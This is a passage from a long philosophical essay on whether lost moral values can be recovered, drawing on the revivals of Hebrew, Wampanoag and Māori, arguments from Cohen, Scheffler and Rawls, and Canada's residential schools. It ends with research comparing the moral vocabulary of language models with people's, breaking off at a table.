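A few communities have started speaking a language again after everyday speech in it had stopped or nearly stopped. They are a good test of any claim that a value is unrecoverable, because if lost values can come back anywhere, they should have come back there. The revivers of Hebrew, Wampanoag and Māori started with very different resources. Jews had read, written and prayed in Hebrew for some seventeen centuries without speaking it at home. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had a large collection of old documents but no speakers. The Māori of New Zealand still had tens of thousands of fluent speakers, though most were middle-aged or older.

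### Hebrew and its revivers

By about 200 CE, Hebrew was no longer anyone's mother tongue. Jewish boys still learned it to pray and study, rabbis wrote legal rulings in it, and by the nineteenth century people were publishing novels and newspapers in it. In 1881 Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a journalist from the Russian empire, moved to Jerusalem, where he raised his son to speak only Hebrew. One household could not do much alone, but teachers in Jewish farming settlements also began to teach in Hebrew, and immigrants who spoke Yiddish, Arabic or Ladino needed a common language. Their children spoke Hebrew to each other and later to their own children. Around nine million people speak it now.

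The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann denies that Israelis today speak ancient Hebrew brought back to life. In *Sleeping beauties awake*, Zuckermann (2012) calls the revival of Hebrew the most successful known reclamation of a language, but says the result is "a very different language" from that of the Bible. He prefers to call it Israeli. The revivers had grown up speaking other languages, mostly Yiddish, and could not put aside their lifelong habits. In *Hybridity versus Revivability*, Zuckermann (2009) concludes that people are unlikely to revive a language nobody speaks without "cross-fertilization" from their own mother tongues, so the result would probably be a hybrid.

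According to a review of his book *Revivalistics* in LINGUIST List, he explains the mixture by two principles. The founder principle is that the first generation of speakers strongly influences a language even if they are few. The congruence principle is that a feature is more likely to enter the revived language if several of the revivers' languages share it. For example, the Israeli greeting *ma nishma* literally means "what is heard?", and Yiddish, Polish and Russian all have greetings built the same way.

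Other linguists hold the traditional view that Israelis speak a Semitic language, revived Hebrew. *Language Revival and Multiple Causation* traces this view to Haiim Rosén and Chaim Rabin. Its defenders can point out that the language's verbs and most of its basic words come from Hebrew, and that mixture is normal, since English speakers took thousands of words from French without ceasing to speak English. Zuckermann's best answer is that English always had native speakers to absorb the French words, whereas the revivers of Hebrew had no native speakers to correct them. The history was therefore unusual, but that doesn't settle how much mixture makes a new language, which may be partly a question of what to call it.

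For anyone interested in values, it matters more whether speakers can understand the old texts. Zuckermann and Holzman (2014) argue in *Let my people know!* that Israeli schools fail to teach most pupils to understand the Hebrew Bible because everyone assumes pupils already speak its language. Elsewhere they call this assumption a religious myth in disguise. A pupil will look up the words of a text he knows is foreign, but may not if he thinks he can already read it, like the modern reader who misunderstands "in mourning". Still, English pupils also struggle with Chaucer, and an Israeli child can follow much more of Genesis than an English child can of *Beowulf*.

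### Religious words in secular use

The revivers of Hebrew needed words for modern things and often took them from religion. In traditional Jewish ethics, *bitahon* is trust in God, a virtue that a person can cultivate. In Israel the Ministry of Defence is *misrad ha-bitahon*, and most people hear the word as "security". *Mishkan* was the name of the sacred tent that the Israelites carried through the desert, and it is now used for the home of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Zuckermann says the word makes members of parliament sound like "angels or seraphs", and complains that the official translation, "the Knesset Building", misses the word's holiness.

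In a 1926 letter, Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, warned that the religious force of Hebrew would one day return to trouble the people around him in Jerusalem, who believed they had made the language secular. *Blorít* (Yadin and Zuckermann, 2009) quotes his claim that it is "absolutely impossible to empty out words filled to bursting".

This seems wrong as a claim about individual speakers. An Israeli who reads about the defence budget can use *bitahon* without thinking of God. But Scholem was right that the old meanings remained available. Zuckermann reports that some ultra-Orthodox Jews have tried to win over secular Jews by using secular expressions as a shortcut back to religious ideas, which he calls a "lexical vendetta". They can attempt this because observant Jews never stopped using the religious senses. A secular Israeli who wants to learn trust in God can join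 people who already practise it, so it is a real option in Williams's terms.

When Jews revived spoken Hebrew, they brought back its use in everyday conversation. Their religious values did not need reviving, because Jews had never stopped praying and studying. We can therefore learn less about lost values from this revival than its fame suggests.

### Wampanoag from documents

Nobody had spoken the Wampanoag language for six generations when Jessie Little Doe Baird and others began their language project in 1993. She explains in The Cambridge Language Collective's *Hearing the Unheard III* that ministers had preached against Indian ways, and that settlers would not employ or trade with people who did not use English.

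Much Wampanoag writing survived. Missionaries printed a complete Bible in the language in 1663, and GBH's *This lost Native language of Massachusetts is waking up again* (2016) lists Wampanoag people's letters, wills and deeds. In *Testimony of the Honorable Jessie Little Doe Baird*, Baird (2018) told a Senate committee that the surviving documents were the largest body of Native writing in North America. She trained in linguistics at MIT and used related Algonquian languages to fill gaps in the record, as one might guess a lost Italian word from Spanish and French. By 2018 the revival project's dictionary had more than 12,000 entries. According to Cultural Survival, Baird's daughter became the first native speaker in over a century.

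The number of Wôpanâak speakers depends on how well someone must speak to count. GBH reported 15 adult speakers in 2016, with about 75 children at various levels, and The Christian Science Monitor's *The Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe reclaims its language* later put the number at more than 100. In AILDI's *Wôpanâak Language Reclamation Project (WLRP)*, a profile for a language institute in Arizona, the project's staff estimated that there were over 500 students but only five to ten advanced speakers. Geist (2024), in *Mashpee Wampanoag teacher helps design national survey of Indigenous languages*, quotes Baird's figure of 4,000 Wampanoag people whom the project has to serve.

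Some religious uses have returned with the language. Tobias Vanderhoop, then the project's interim director, told The Cambridge Language Collective that he could now pray and sing to his ancestors in Wampanoag, even if it sounded like "baby talk" to them. The language may also explain why Wampanoag people put pine branches on or near a body at funerals, a custom that outlasted the language. In New America's *Native Language Reclamation Through Early Childhood Education* (2022), the linguist and head teacher Nitana Hicks Greendeer says that Wampanoag grammar treats "pine" as an animate noun and all other trees as inanimate. On her account, mourners were placing a symbol of life beside the dead. They had kept the practice but lost some of their understanding of it.

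Her explanation is attractive but hard to check. Algonquian languages class nouns as animate or inanimate in ways that often look arbitrary. In Ojibwe, for instance, kettles and raspberries are animate but strawberries are not. Pines also stay green in winter, which could have suggested life to speakers of any language. We can no longer ask the mourners of 1750, who could have said why they brought pine.

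Baird's examples about land are stronger because they concern the meanings of words as well as their grammatical classes. She told the Senate committee that *nutahkeem*, "my land", is better understood as "my land that is not separate from my body", and that the language has no other way to say it. The verb *nupunuhshâm* means both "I have fallen down" and "I have lost my land rights". Deeds containing the verb show what people used it for. A Wampanoag child who learns it can grasp something of what losing land meant to her ancestors, though she may own her house under Massachusetts law like anyone else.

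Much of the Wampanoag language was still recoverable in 1990, though it would have been easy to call it unrecoverable. "Dormant" would have been more accurate, because the documents could support a revival once trained people were willing to spend years on them. But the documents preserve what people had reason to write down, and are much less likely to show how a grandmother teased a boy who boasted.

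### Māori between grandparents and schools

Many Māori parents stopped passing on their language, *te reo*, in the decades after the Second World War, as families moved to towns and schools expected English. Older people still spoke it fluently. In 1982 Māori communities opened the first *kōhanga reo*, or "language nests", preschools where elders spoke only Māori to the small children they looked after. The children learned the language from their grandparents' generation, since many of their parents could not teach it. In 1987 Parliament made Māori an official language, and schools that taught in Māori took on the older children.

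The *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025*, from the Māori Language Commission (Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori), shows mixed results for the language's revival. The number of people who could hold an everyday conversation in Māori fell from 160,527 in 2001 to 148,395 in 2013, then rose to a record 213,849 in 2023, about 85% of whom were Māori. But the share of Māori who could do this fell from 24.8% in 2001 to 20.5% in 2023. Data specialist Kirikowhai Mikaere advises looking at the number rather than the percentage, because the Māori population has grown so much and the census has changed its methods (RNZ, 2024).

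Use at home is a greater worry. The share of Māori who mainly spoke Māori at home fell from 2.6% in 2013 to 1.8% in 2018. Over the same period, the share of Māori aged 65 and over who could speak it at least fairly well fell from 29% to 20%, while among those in their early twenties it rose from 18% to 20%. This is probably because people who grew up with the language are dying and people who learned it at school are taking their place. The government wants 150,000 Māori aged 15 and over to use Māori as much as English by 2040, but the forecast in the commission's report is fewer than 69,000.

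Māori elders could still explain *mana*, roughly a person's standing and authority, and correct a child who got it wrong, so revivalists did not have to reconstruct moral concepts from documents. That advantage will shrink if families stop speaking Māori at home, even if the census keeps recording more speakers.

### When a tradition is invented

Critics may object that people who shape what they revive are making up a past rather than recovering one. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger made this worry famous with their essay collection *The Invention of Tradition* (1983). Hobsbawm used "invented tradition" for ritual or symbolic practices that teach values by repetition and imply a largely fictitious continuity with the past. In one of the essays, Hugh Trevor-Roper argued that an English ironmaster invented the short kilt, supposedly the ancient dress of the Scottish Highlands,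 in the eighteenth century. The tartan patterns for each clan came later.

Hobsbawm contrasted invented traditions with custom, which people adapt over time. In his example, what judges do is custom, while their wigs and robes are tradition. The anthropologists Richard Handler and Jocelyn Linnekin replied in *Tradition, Genuine or Spurious* (1984) that this distinction fails because people always select and reinterpret what they take from the past, so no tradition would be genuine if it had to be passed down unchanged.

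Change alone does not make a tradition false. The Crow learned their Sun Dance from the Shoshone in 1941, but it is still theirs. It doesn't follow that all traditions are equally invented. One practical difference is whether people will let evidence about the past correct them. Greendeer's colleagues had been teaching children to say *nutus8ees* for "I'm called" (the 8 stands for an "oo" sound). When they noticed that stress patterns in other documents suggested *nutus8wees*, they met to discuss whether they had the word wrong. By contrast, few men have given up their clan kilts because of Trevor-Roper's argument that clan tartans are a modern invention.

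That test shows whether people are trying to recover something, but not how far they have succeeded. A kilt can mean a great deal to the man who wears it at his daughter's wedding. Wearing one has become a real Scottish custom, even if it is a poor guide to how Highlanders lived in 1600.

Ranger's own essay described a different danger in colonial Africa. Officials who wanted to respect African custom wrote it down as fixed rules, although people had been used to arguing about and adjusting it. A government can therefore change a custom by recognising it, and New Zealand's judges have had reason to keep this risk in mind.

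### Mana in the Supreme Court

*Tikanga* is the Māori word for the right way of doing things, and covers customary law as well as manners. Māori communities kept practising it after colonisation, but New Zealand's courts gave it little weight for a long time. Recently the courts have given it more. The northern Albanians who returned to the Kanun, by contrast, did so because their courts were weak.

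The leading case concerned Peter Ellis, a childcare worker who was not Māori. In 1993 a court convicted him of sixteen sexual offences against seven children. Two appeals failed in the 1990s. According to ABlawg's *Tikanga Maori*, the Supreme Court gave him permission to appeal again in 2019, and he died five weeks later. He had finished his sentence long before and mainly wanted to clear his name and his family's. A criminal appeal ordinarily ends when the appellant dies.

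The judges suggested that Ellis's lawyers address tikanga, as RNZ's *Peter Ellis Supreme Court decision reaffirms tikanga relevance to legal framework* reports. The lawyers then argued that a person's mana continues after death and extends to the wider family, so Ellis and his relatives still had something at stake, as The Conversation's *By allowing the Peter Ellis appeal to continue, the Supreme Court recognises* explains. The court allowed the appeal to continue by three votes to two, and in a separate judgment all five judges quashed the convictions. In its reasons, the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2022) unanimously accepted that tikanga has a place in the development of the common law wherever it is relevant.

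It is less clear how much mana affected the result. English-speaking lawyers have their own idea of a good name, and the judges might have let the appeal continue on that basis alone. Mana also did not obviously favour Ellis, since the children who had accused him, and their families, have mana too. If judges treat the word as a synonym for "reputation", they adopt it without much of the concept. The court took some care to avoid this by obtaining a statement from experts in tikanga. *Weaving tikanga Māori and the common law into new cloth*, a commentary by the law firm Chapman Tripp, says that courts should no longer look at tikanga through a "Pākehā lens" (that of New Zealanders of European descent) and that tikanga may now decide a case. It adds that lower courts have little guidance on what to do when the parties disagree about what tikanga requires.

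The Law Association of New Zealand published the view that a criminal appeal was not the ideal occasion for such a ruling, and noted that the two dissenting judges had wanted the Law Commission to finish its work on tikanga first. The commission published its study, *He Poutama*, in 2023. In February 2024 the Supreme Court let Mike Smith, a Māori climate campaigner, take his claim against seven large companies to trial, and said the trial court would have to consider tikanga.

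Tikanga never lost its authority among the Māori who lived by it, so the authority it has regained is in the state's courts. That is a real change, but a judge might consider mana simply because a higher court has told her to. A nephew who wants to clear his dead uncle's name because he shares the shame has a more direct reason to care about it. Ellis's family seem to have felt something like this before anyone mentioned mana to them, which may be why the concept could help people who had not grown up with it.

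### Criteria for recovery

These cases suggest what to look for when someone says that a value has come back.

People have recovered their understanding of a value when they can say why it mattered and apply its words to new cases, as the Crow elders did with the elephants. They should also be willing to change their minds when an old record or an older speaker shows they are wrong.

People have recovered a practice when they regularly act in ways that those around them recognize as living by the value it expresses. Newcomers should be able to learn it from ordinary participants. If everyone still has to learn it from the few experts who reconstructed it, the practice could end when those experts retire.

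A value has regained its authority when people give something up to act on it and think less of those who don't. Approving of it is not enough. In a 2024 New Zealand survey, 74% of adults agreed that Māori is an important part of the country's culture, but only 48% were open to improving their own Māori.

A revived value doesn't have to be exactly like the old one to count as recovered, since living values change too. People may also recover one part without the others. Statistics Canada's *Indigenous Peoples Thematic Series* counts "silent speakers", who understand their mother tongue but no longer speak it. They make up 7.6% of the 185,510 people in Canada with an Indigenous mother tongue. Many also know when and how people used to say things, and to speak the language again they mainly need someone to talk to.

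| | Hebrew | Wampanoag | Māori |
|---|---|---|---|
| What survived | Continuous reading, writing and prayer | A Bible, letters, wills and deeds | Fluent older speakers |
| Speakers now | Around nine million | Five to ten advanced, over 500 students | 213,849 who can hold an everyday conversation |
| Understanding | Never lost among observant Jews; patchy among secular speakers | Partly recovered, with gaps that nobody alive can fill | Never lost, but fewer old people can pass it on |
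| Practice | Everyday speech fully recovered | Recovered in classes, prayer and ceremony, and in very few homes | Growing in schools and public life, declining at home |
| Authority | Complete for the language; the old religious values bind only some speakers | Strong among those committed to the revival, doubted by others | Continuous for many Māori; growing in the courts |

The number of people who speak a revived language is a poor guide to how many old values have returned. Hebrew has by far the most speakers, but a secular Israeli may know less about *bitahon* as a virtue than a Yiddish-speaking tailor did in 1850. A Wampanoag beginner who knows only a few hundred words may use most of them to pray.

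### What a revival needs

All three revivals depended on people who had learned the language from whatever survived and then spent years teaching it to others. Hebrew had many candidates, since any educated Jewish man could read it, but Wampanoag had almost none. Baird told the Senate committee that a fluent speaker has to spend at least 25 hours a week with an apprentice to produce a competent teacher. *After decades of work, tribes overcome language revitalization barriers* (Hughes, 2026) describes how Julian Lang spent decades talking to elders and deciphering a linguist's century-old field notes to rebuild the structure of Karuk, a language of northern California.

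Such work is expensive and easy to interrupt. The Wampanoag project's staff said that people's progress had stalled for two or three years and that teachers leave when there is no money to pay them. In April 2023 the Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe took over the project's school. The tribe still teaches the language there but no longer runs the school as the project's immersion school. In 2026 the Osage Nation in Oklahoma closed its own immersion school for lack of money a week before the school year began, leaving nearly 100 pupils without places (Hughes 2026, *Osage school closure delivers blow to tribe's language revitalization*).

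Money and teachers are not enough to restore a language to everyday use, though, as the Irish found. When most of Ireland became self-governing in 1922, Irish had native speakers in the west, a large literature and the support of a government that hoped to make it the country's ordinary language again. Schools taught it to nearly every child. In the 2022 census, about 1.87 million people said they could speak Irish, but fewer than 72,000 spoke it every day outside education. The language survives and many people are fond of it, but the attempt to restore it as everyday speech failed.

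People lacked occasions when they needed to speak Irish. Jewish immigrants from Warsaw and Baghdad had no other common language, so their children had to speak Hebrew in the playground, whereas two children leaving an Irish lesson in Dublin could talk to each other in English. Teaching a lost value in school would probably meet the same difficulty. Every child in Leeds could pass an examination on the stages of mourning, and their families would still not expect a widow to wear mauve.

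## Whether unrecoverable loss counts against a moral change

The critics who campaigned against elaborate mourning would probably be pleased that a widow in Leeds can no longer bring it back. Anyone who thinks they should regret this has to say what was bad about the change. One answer is that people lost something valuable. Another is that they lost the means of finding out whether the change was a mistake, which would matter even if half-mourning were worthless.

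### Reasons to keep what people already value

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen was a socialist, but in one of his last essays, *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. He rejects the idea that valuable things matter only for the amount of value they contain, which would imply that people should destroy one whenever they could make a better one from its pieces.

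*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) uses Michelangelo's *David* to illustrate Cohen's bias in favour of keeping existing valuable things. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material and later realised he could destroy it and reuse the material for an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen's view implies that Michelangelo should leave *David* alone, because it has value as the particular thing it is. Other things have personal value for someone who shares a history with them, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one. Cohen allows that a large enough improvement can outweigh the bias, but he thinks people should still lament what they replace.

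A practice is also a particular thing with a history, so the argument extends fairly naturally to half-mourning or counting coup. But one of Cohen's two kinds of value outlasts the other. Half-mourning had personal value for people who had lived with it, and nearly all of them are dead. If it also had value as the particular custom it was, that value did not depend on anyone's attitude, so the custom's end is still a loss now.

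Pugh and colleagues think that personal value usually gives people the stronger reason to preserve something. If Michelangelo had just finished *Eve* and wanted to break it up to make something better, far fewer people would object, because nobody would have a history with it yet. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly suggests that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's cases. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), Quigley bases the reason for preserving things on the pain people feel when they lose something they are attached to. If that were the only reason to preserve a value, the reason would disappear with the last person attached to the value. A government could then remove the objection to abolishing a value by making sure that children never became attached to it.

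Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's essay in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, raises the difficulty that, given a bias towards what exists, people who should have refused a change should be glad of it afterwards. To use invented numbers, suppose an old custom is worth 10, and the bias adds 3 because the custom exists. A new custom worth 12 falls short of that total, so people should keep the old one. But if they adopt the new custom anyway, it also gains 3 and now counts for 15, against 13 for the custom they gave up. This is awkward for Cohen's theory, but it is a plausible description of what happens after a moral change, when people acquire reasons to prefer whatever they have ended up with.

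Bader also points out that, on Cohen's account, people have nothing to regret when they lose something that would have been replaced whatever they did. That is hard to believe of the Crow, who could not have saved the buffalo but had good reason to regret what disappeared with them.

Traditions seem to give people another kind of reason. Samuel Scheffler's essay "The Normativity of Tradition" (2010; excerpted in *Scheffler* by God and the Good Life, a Notre Dame philosophy course) begins with a dilemma. If people follow a tradition only because others did so before them, they have no good reason, since they could say the same of anything anyone has ever done. If they follow it because it expresses a good principle, they could follow the principle without the tradition.

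Scheffler replies with twelve considerations in favour of following a tradition. Many of them depend on people having kept it up together for generations. A tradition contains more experience than one person could gain in a lifetime. People may feel loyal to relatives who cared about it. They may also see themselves as "heir to, and custodian of" values that others preserved, and so as part of a chain that began before they were born and will continue after they die.

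The widow's Jewish neighbour has reasons like these for keeping the seven days of *shiva*, but the widow has none of them for wearing mauve, because nobody handed half-mourning down to her. Persuading her friends to join in would not give her those reasons. People who revive a practice from records may therefore need generations to recover some of the reasons their ancestors had for it.

Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, objects that Scheffler explains why people value traditions for their own sake but doesn't show that it is rational to do so. If a tradition is valuable because it stores experience or gives everyone the same day of rest, it is a means to something else, and people could replace it with a better means. This is a good objection to those two reasons, but it is weaker against the wish to be an heir and custodian, because a custom designed last year cannot satisfy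 that wish, however useful it is.

### Loss without injustice

Isaiah Berlin thought people cannot avoid losses of this kind because some great goods are incompatible. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he wrote, "We are doomed to choose, and every choice may entail an irreparable loss." A society that treats everyone as an equal cannot also keep the honour of British duellists, which depended on gentlemen having inferiors they would not fight.

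John Rawls agreed that no society has room for every way of life. He thought that worthy ones may die out too, even under just institutions, but he denied that this is necessarily an injustice to their followers. A religion that can survive only by controlling the government and persecuting its rivals will dwindle in a free society, and its believers are not entitled to the conditions it needs. In his view, the followers of a lost way of life have a complaint only if the conditions that ended it were unjust.

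This seems right about the people who held the value. It leaves out later generations, who may need something their ancestors gave up fairly.

### Foot-binding

For centuries, many Chinese mothers bound their young daughters' feet, bending the toes under the sole until the bones broke. People took small feet as a sign that a girl was modest, disciplined and fit to marry. The custom disappeared in the first half of the twentieth century. Hardly anybody wants it back, even though it had much of what Scheffler finds valuable in a tradition, including daughters' loyalty to their mothers and the generations of women who had passed it on.

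Cohen can answer that his bias protects only what is valuable. But Bader asks how Cohen would treat bad things that already exist. If their existence counted against them, just as it counts in favour of good things, people would have reason to swap a bad custom for a slightly worse one. Suppose a custom is worth −10 but counts as −13 because it exists. People would then have reason to replace it with a new one worth −12. Once adopted, the new custom would count as −15, so they should replace it with one worth −14, and so on until they were miserable. If existence makes no difference to bad things, Cohen needs to explain why it matters for good ones.

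Some things of value probably disappeared with foot-binding, such as the skill of the women who embroidered the tiny shoes. A woman who can run because her feet were never bound is not obliged to lament their loss. The end of the custom was welcome because mothers stopped binding their daughters' feet and the values behind the practice no longer gave them a reason to.

Losing the ability to understand those values as well would be unwelcome. A reader who could not see why a loving mother broke her daughter's toes would have to conclude that millions of women were cruel. She would also be less likely to notice if she hurt her own daughter to improve the girl's prospects. People can therefore be right to end a practice and its authority and still have good reason to keep their understanding of it.

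### Loss by choice and loss by force

Chinese reformers formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. These parents knew what they were rejecting, and their promises meant that a girl with natural feet now had families to marry into.

Other values have disappeared because someone set out to destroy them. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, coined the word "genocide" with such cases in mind. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, Lemkin (1944) used it for a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life, including its language, religion and institutions, and said this need not involve killing everyone at once. The oppressor first destroys the group's way of life and then imposes another. A German decree of August 1940, for example, made German the only language of instruction in Luxembourg's schools.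 In the parts of Poland that Germany annexed, the occupiers kept young Poles out of the liberal arts, apparently because they feared such studies would encourage independent Polish thinking.

Moses writes in *The Holocaust, Genocide and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem* that the United Nations narrowed Lemkin's broad concept of genocide in the 1948 Genocide Convention. The convention does not cover the destruction of a culture as such, but it does cover the forcible transfer of children from one group to another.

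*Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), a report by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, calls Canada's treatment of Indigenous peoples "cultural genocide", which it defines as the destruction of the structures and practices that allow a group to continue as a group. The federal government estimates that at least 150,000 First Nation, Métis and Inuit children attended the residential schools. The commission found that Canada took them from their parents mainly "to break their link to their culture and identity", not to educate them. John A. Macdonald, the first prime minister, had given this reason in 1883, when he told the House of Commons that a child who attended school on a reserve still lived with his parents and kept their habits and way of thinking.

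The residential schools separated children from the people who could have told them what their families valued. Even someone who thought those values mistaken could see that this wronged the children, because they never had the chance to judge for themselves. Force alone does not explain the wrong, since governments have also used force against foot-binding and slavery. When a law against foot-binding protects a girl from injury, her grandmother can still tell her why women used to do it.

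How a value was lost also affects what people should do about it later. Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, argues that preserving a culture can be obligatory as part of resisting colonialism and racism. If so, the grandchildren of residential-school pupils may have a reason to recover a lost ceremony, and they would not have that reason if their grandparents had freely abandoned it. Many losses are harder to classify as forced or free, such as when Hualapai parents who had been taught in English at school spoke English to their children.

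### The reversibility argument

Someone who is unsure whether an old value was good can still object to losing it for good. The objection runs as follows.

1. Moral judgement is fallible, so people may be wrong when they judge a change to be an improvement.
2. A legitimate change leaves people room to correct it if it was a mistake.
3. To correct it, they need the concepts in which someone could defend the old value.
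4. So a change that destroys those concepts is suspect.

The Canadian officials are good evidence that moral judgement is fallible. In 1947 George Dorey of the United Church told a parliamentary committee that he questioned whether there was such a thing as "native religion". Six years later J. E. Andrews, the principal of a school in Kenora, Ontario, wrote that assimilation was the only hope for Canada's Indians. They seem to have been as sure of their views as most people now are that those views were wrong.

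However, people can be fallible in general and still have very little doubt about a particular case. The chance that abolishing slavery was a mistake is too small to affect what anyone should do. The people who lived by the old value were fallible too, and they may have lacked the concepts to criticise it. If every respectable woman a girl knew had bound feet, she may have been able to think of natural feet only as a disgrace. A moral change can supply concepts that people lacked, as well as destroy ones they had.

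Requiring a legitimate change to leave room for correction is too strong if it means that people must be able to restore the old practice easily. Countries write bans on slavery into their constitutions to make slavery hard to bring back, and few people think this makes the bans illegitimate. But their citizens can still read what slaveholders wrote in their own defence and see why it fails. A more defensible requirement is that people remain able to discover a mistake, even if correcting it would be difficult.

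Even this is hard to apply to changes that nobody decided on. The women who made half-mourning unrecognizable by buying black party dresses did nothing illegitimate. In such cases it makes more sense to treat the loss of a concept as a reason to look into the change than as an accusation against anyone.

People also do not always need the old concepts to correct a mistake. Colleagues who have never heard of half-mourning can still feel awkward about whether to invite a bereaved woman to a party, and they could invent a new signal that worked just as well. People who have lost a concept may still suffer from the lack of what it provided, but they find it harder to trace the trouble to its cause or to think of the old value as a possible remedy. So the premise should be only that losing the concepts makes correction less likely.

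With these revisions, the argument supports examining a moral change more carefully if it would destroy people's understanding of a value, especially a value they are likely to need again. Berlin's point is another reason not to conclude more than this. Every large moral change probably makes people lose some concepts, so if any such loss were enough to condemn a change, people could never justify a large one.

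### What it is worth to keep a value recoverable

Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open "option value". A government that leaves a valley dry can still build a dam there later, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. The same reasoning can show how much people lose when they give up a moral value.

Suppose a society gives up a value that has a 10% chance of proving important. If it does prove important, doing without it would mean a loss of 100, while restoring it would mean a loss of only 30. The expected loss is then 3 if people can restore the value and 10 if they can't, so being able to restore it is worth 7.

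This assumes that people always notice when they need the value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they will need it, but because they have lost the concept, the chance that they will need it and notice is only 1%. One time in a hundred, they realise what they need and lose 30 restoring it. Nine times in a hundred, they need the value but don't realise it, and they lose the full 100. Their expected loss is 9.3, even though they could restore the value at any time at a loss of 30.

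| | People need the value and restore it | People need the value and go without | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration possible, concept kept | 10% × 30 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Restoration impossible | 0 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10 |
| Restoration possible, concept lost | 1% × 30 = 0.3 | 9% × 100 = 9 | 9.3 |

In this example, people who have lost the concept gain only 0.7 from being able to restore the value. It would be worth giving up to 6.3 to keep the concept alive, for instance by training people to understand the old records well enough to recognise when they matter.

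The example also shows why a lack of regret is weak evidence that a change did no harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the value was important, and that people regret losing it only if they notice that they need it. While they still have the concept, a lack of regret would prove that they had lost nothing important. Once they have lost the concept, they will feel no regret in 99 cases out of 100, and the value was important in nine of those 99. Finding that nobody misses the value should therefore lower the probability that it was important only from 10% to about 9%.

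The lack of regret about foot-binding is much better evidence than this, because the people who ended the custom had grown up with it and knew why mothers did it. It is worth asking whether those who feel no regret ever understood what they lost. (Regret can mislead as well, since people may long for an old way of life whose costs they have forgotten.)

Keeping a value recoverable can do harm, because an individual can leave an option unused, but a society cannot always stop some of its members from using one. Northern Albanians kept the blood feud recoverable, and when the government weakened, some families took it up again. In the example, a 7% chance that somebody would revive the value and do harm worth 100 would cancel the benefit of being able to restore it. People therefore have more reason to keep a dangerous value understandable than to keep its practice ready for use.

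### Who has to remember

A moral change may be suspect if it destroys understanding, but it would be unreasonable to demand that everyone keep understanding everything their ancestors valued. Perhaps it is enough if someone does, or if the records survive.

Archives are cheap, and they can last longer than any community. The Wampanoag recovered much of their language from old documents after six generations without speakers, but they already knew they had lost it and wanted it back. An archive makes a value easier to restore, but it does not make anyone more likely to notice that they need it. Archives are also easy to attack. Lemkin records that the Germans carried off libraries and archives from Poland, and he quotes a German report that soldiers burned the library of the Talmudic academy in Lublin in a fire that lasted twenty hours.

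A minority that still lives by a value can explain it to outsiders and correct their misunderstandings, so the widow in Leeds could learn more about mourning in stages from her Jewish neighbour than from a museum. But the neighbour keeps *shiva* for her own reasons and has no duty to preserve it for others. Scheffler (2009) argues in *Immigration and the significance of culture* that the legitimate way to preserve a culture is to extend its customs and ideals creatively, not to stop them changing. A minority may also shrink as its children leave, and Rawls thought those children should at least know they are free to leave.

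Dissenters inside the majority can also keep an old value understandable. Anscombe's colleagues at Oxford could learn from her what "ought" might once have meant without sharing her belief in divine law. Dissenters can do this even if they are wrong, and a few of them are enough to keep an argument going. But a few people cannot keep up a practice that needs many participants, so after a generation or two their successors may know how to defend the value without having seen anyone live by it.

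So a society can meet the condition even if only some of its people understand the old value well, as long as others will listen to them. Canada's residential schools failed to wipe out the cultures they attacked, and former pupils forced the country to confront what the schools had done. Pupils could have objected much earlier if anyone in charge had wanted to hear it. Albert Southard, the principal of the Gordon's Reserve school in Saskatchewan, knew that his pupils would object and took that as a reason not to ask them. In 1957 he wrote that his school could never have a student council, because "in so far as the Indian understands the department's policy, he is against it".

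## How the moral language of AI models differs from people's

The widow's colleagues in Leeds, unsure whether to invite her to a party, might now ask a chatbot. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These models are trained on more text than any historian could read, including many old books, so they might help keep a lost value understandable, as archives and dissenters do. That depends partly on whether they use as wide a range of moral language as people do. Researchers have compared the two in several ways and usually found the models' range narrower.

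### Why training could narrow moral language

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text, most of it from web pages, with smaller amounts from books, encyclopedias and computer code. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, point out that this mixture contains much more formal, edited prose than everyday speech and informal writing. Most of it is also in English, which Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, consider a serious concern when people consult models about moral questions in other languages. A model can learn nothing from a Javanese mother correcting her child's choice of a verb for eating unless somebody writes the exchange down.

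In the second stage, developers tune the model to give answers that people, or other models standing in for them, rate highly. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that this process rewards appeals to human rights, universal principles and the avoidance of harm, so models learn to make such appeals whenever a moral dilemma comes up.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) say in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* that both stages of training favour whatever is most common. In the second stage, for example, suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer an answer about kindness and 40 prefer one about family honour. A model that imitated the raters would write about honour four times in ten, but one that always gave the answer most likely to win approval would never write about it, even though nobody had objected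 to it. Developers' methods usually don't go this far, but they also favour the majority's answer.

### Fewer words for obligation

Hart and colleagues counted seven expressions that often state an obligation: "must", "ought to", "need to", "has to", "have to", "had to" and "should". For fiction, they compared 150 stories that people wrote from prompts on a Reddit forum with stories that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the same prompts. People used the seven expressions 25.7 times per 10,000 words, GPT-4o 7.6 times and Claude 9.7 times. Most of GPT-4o's stories contained none.

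The table gives uses per 10,000 words for each kind of writing that Hart and colleagues compared in this way.

| Kind of writing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| News-style narrative | 13.5 | 9.9 (GPT-4o) |
| Answers to questions | 29.2 | 21.8 (ChatGPT) |
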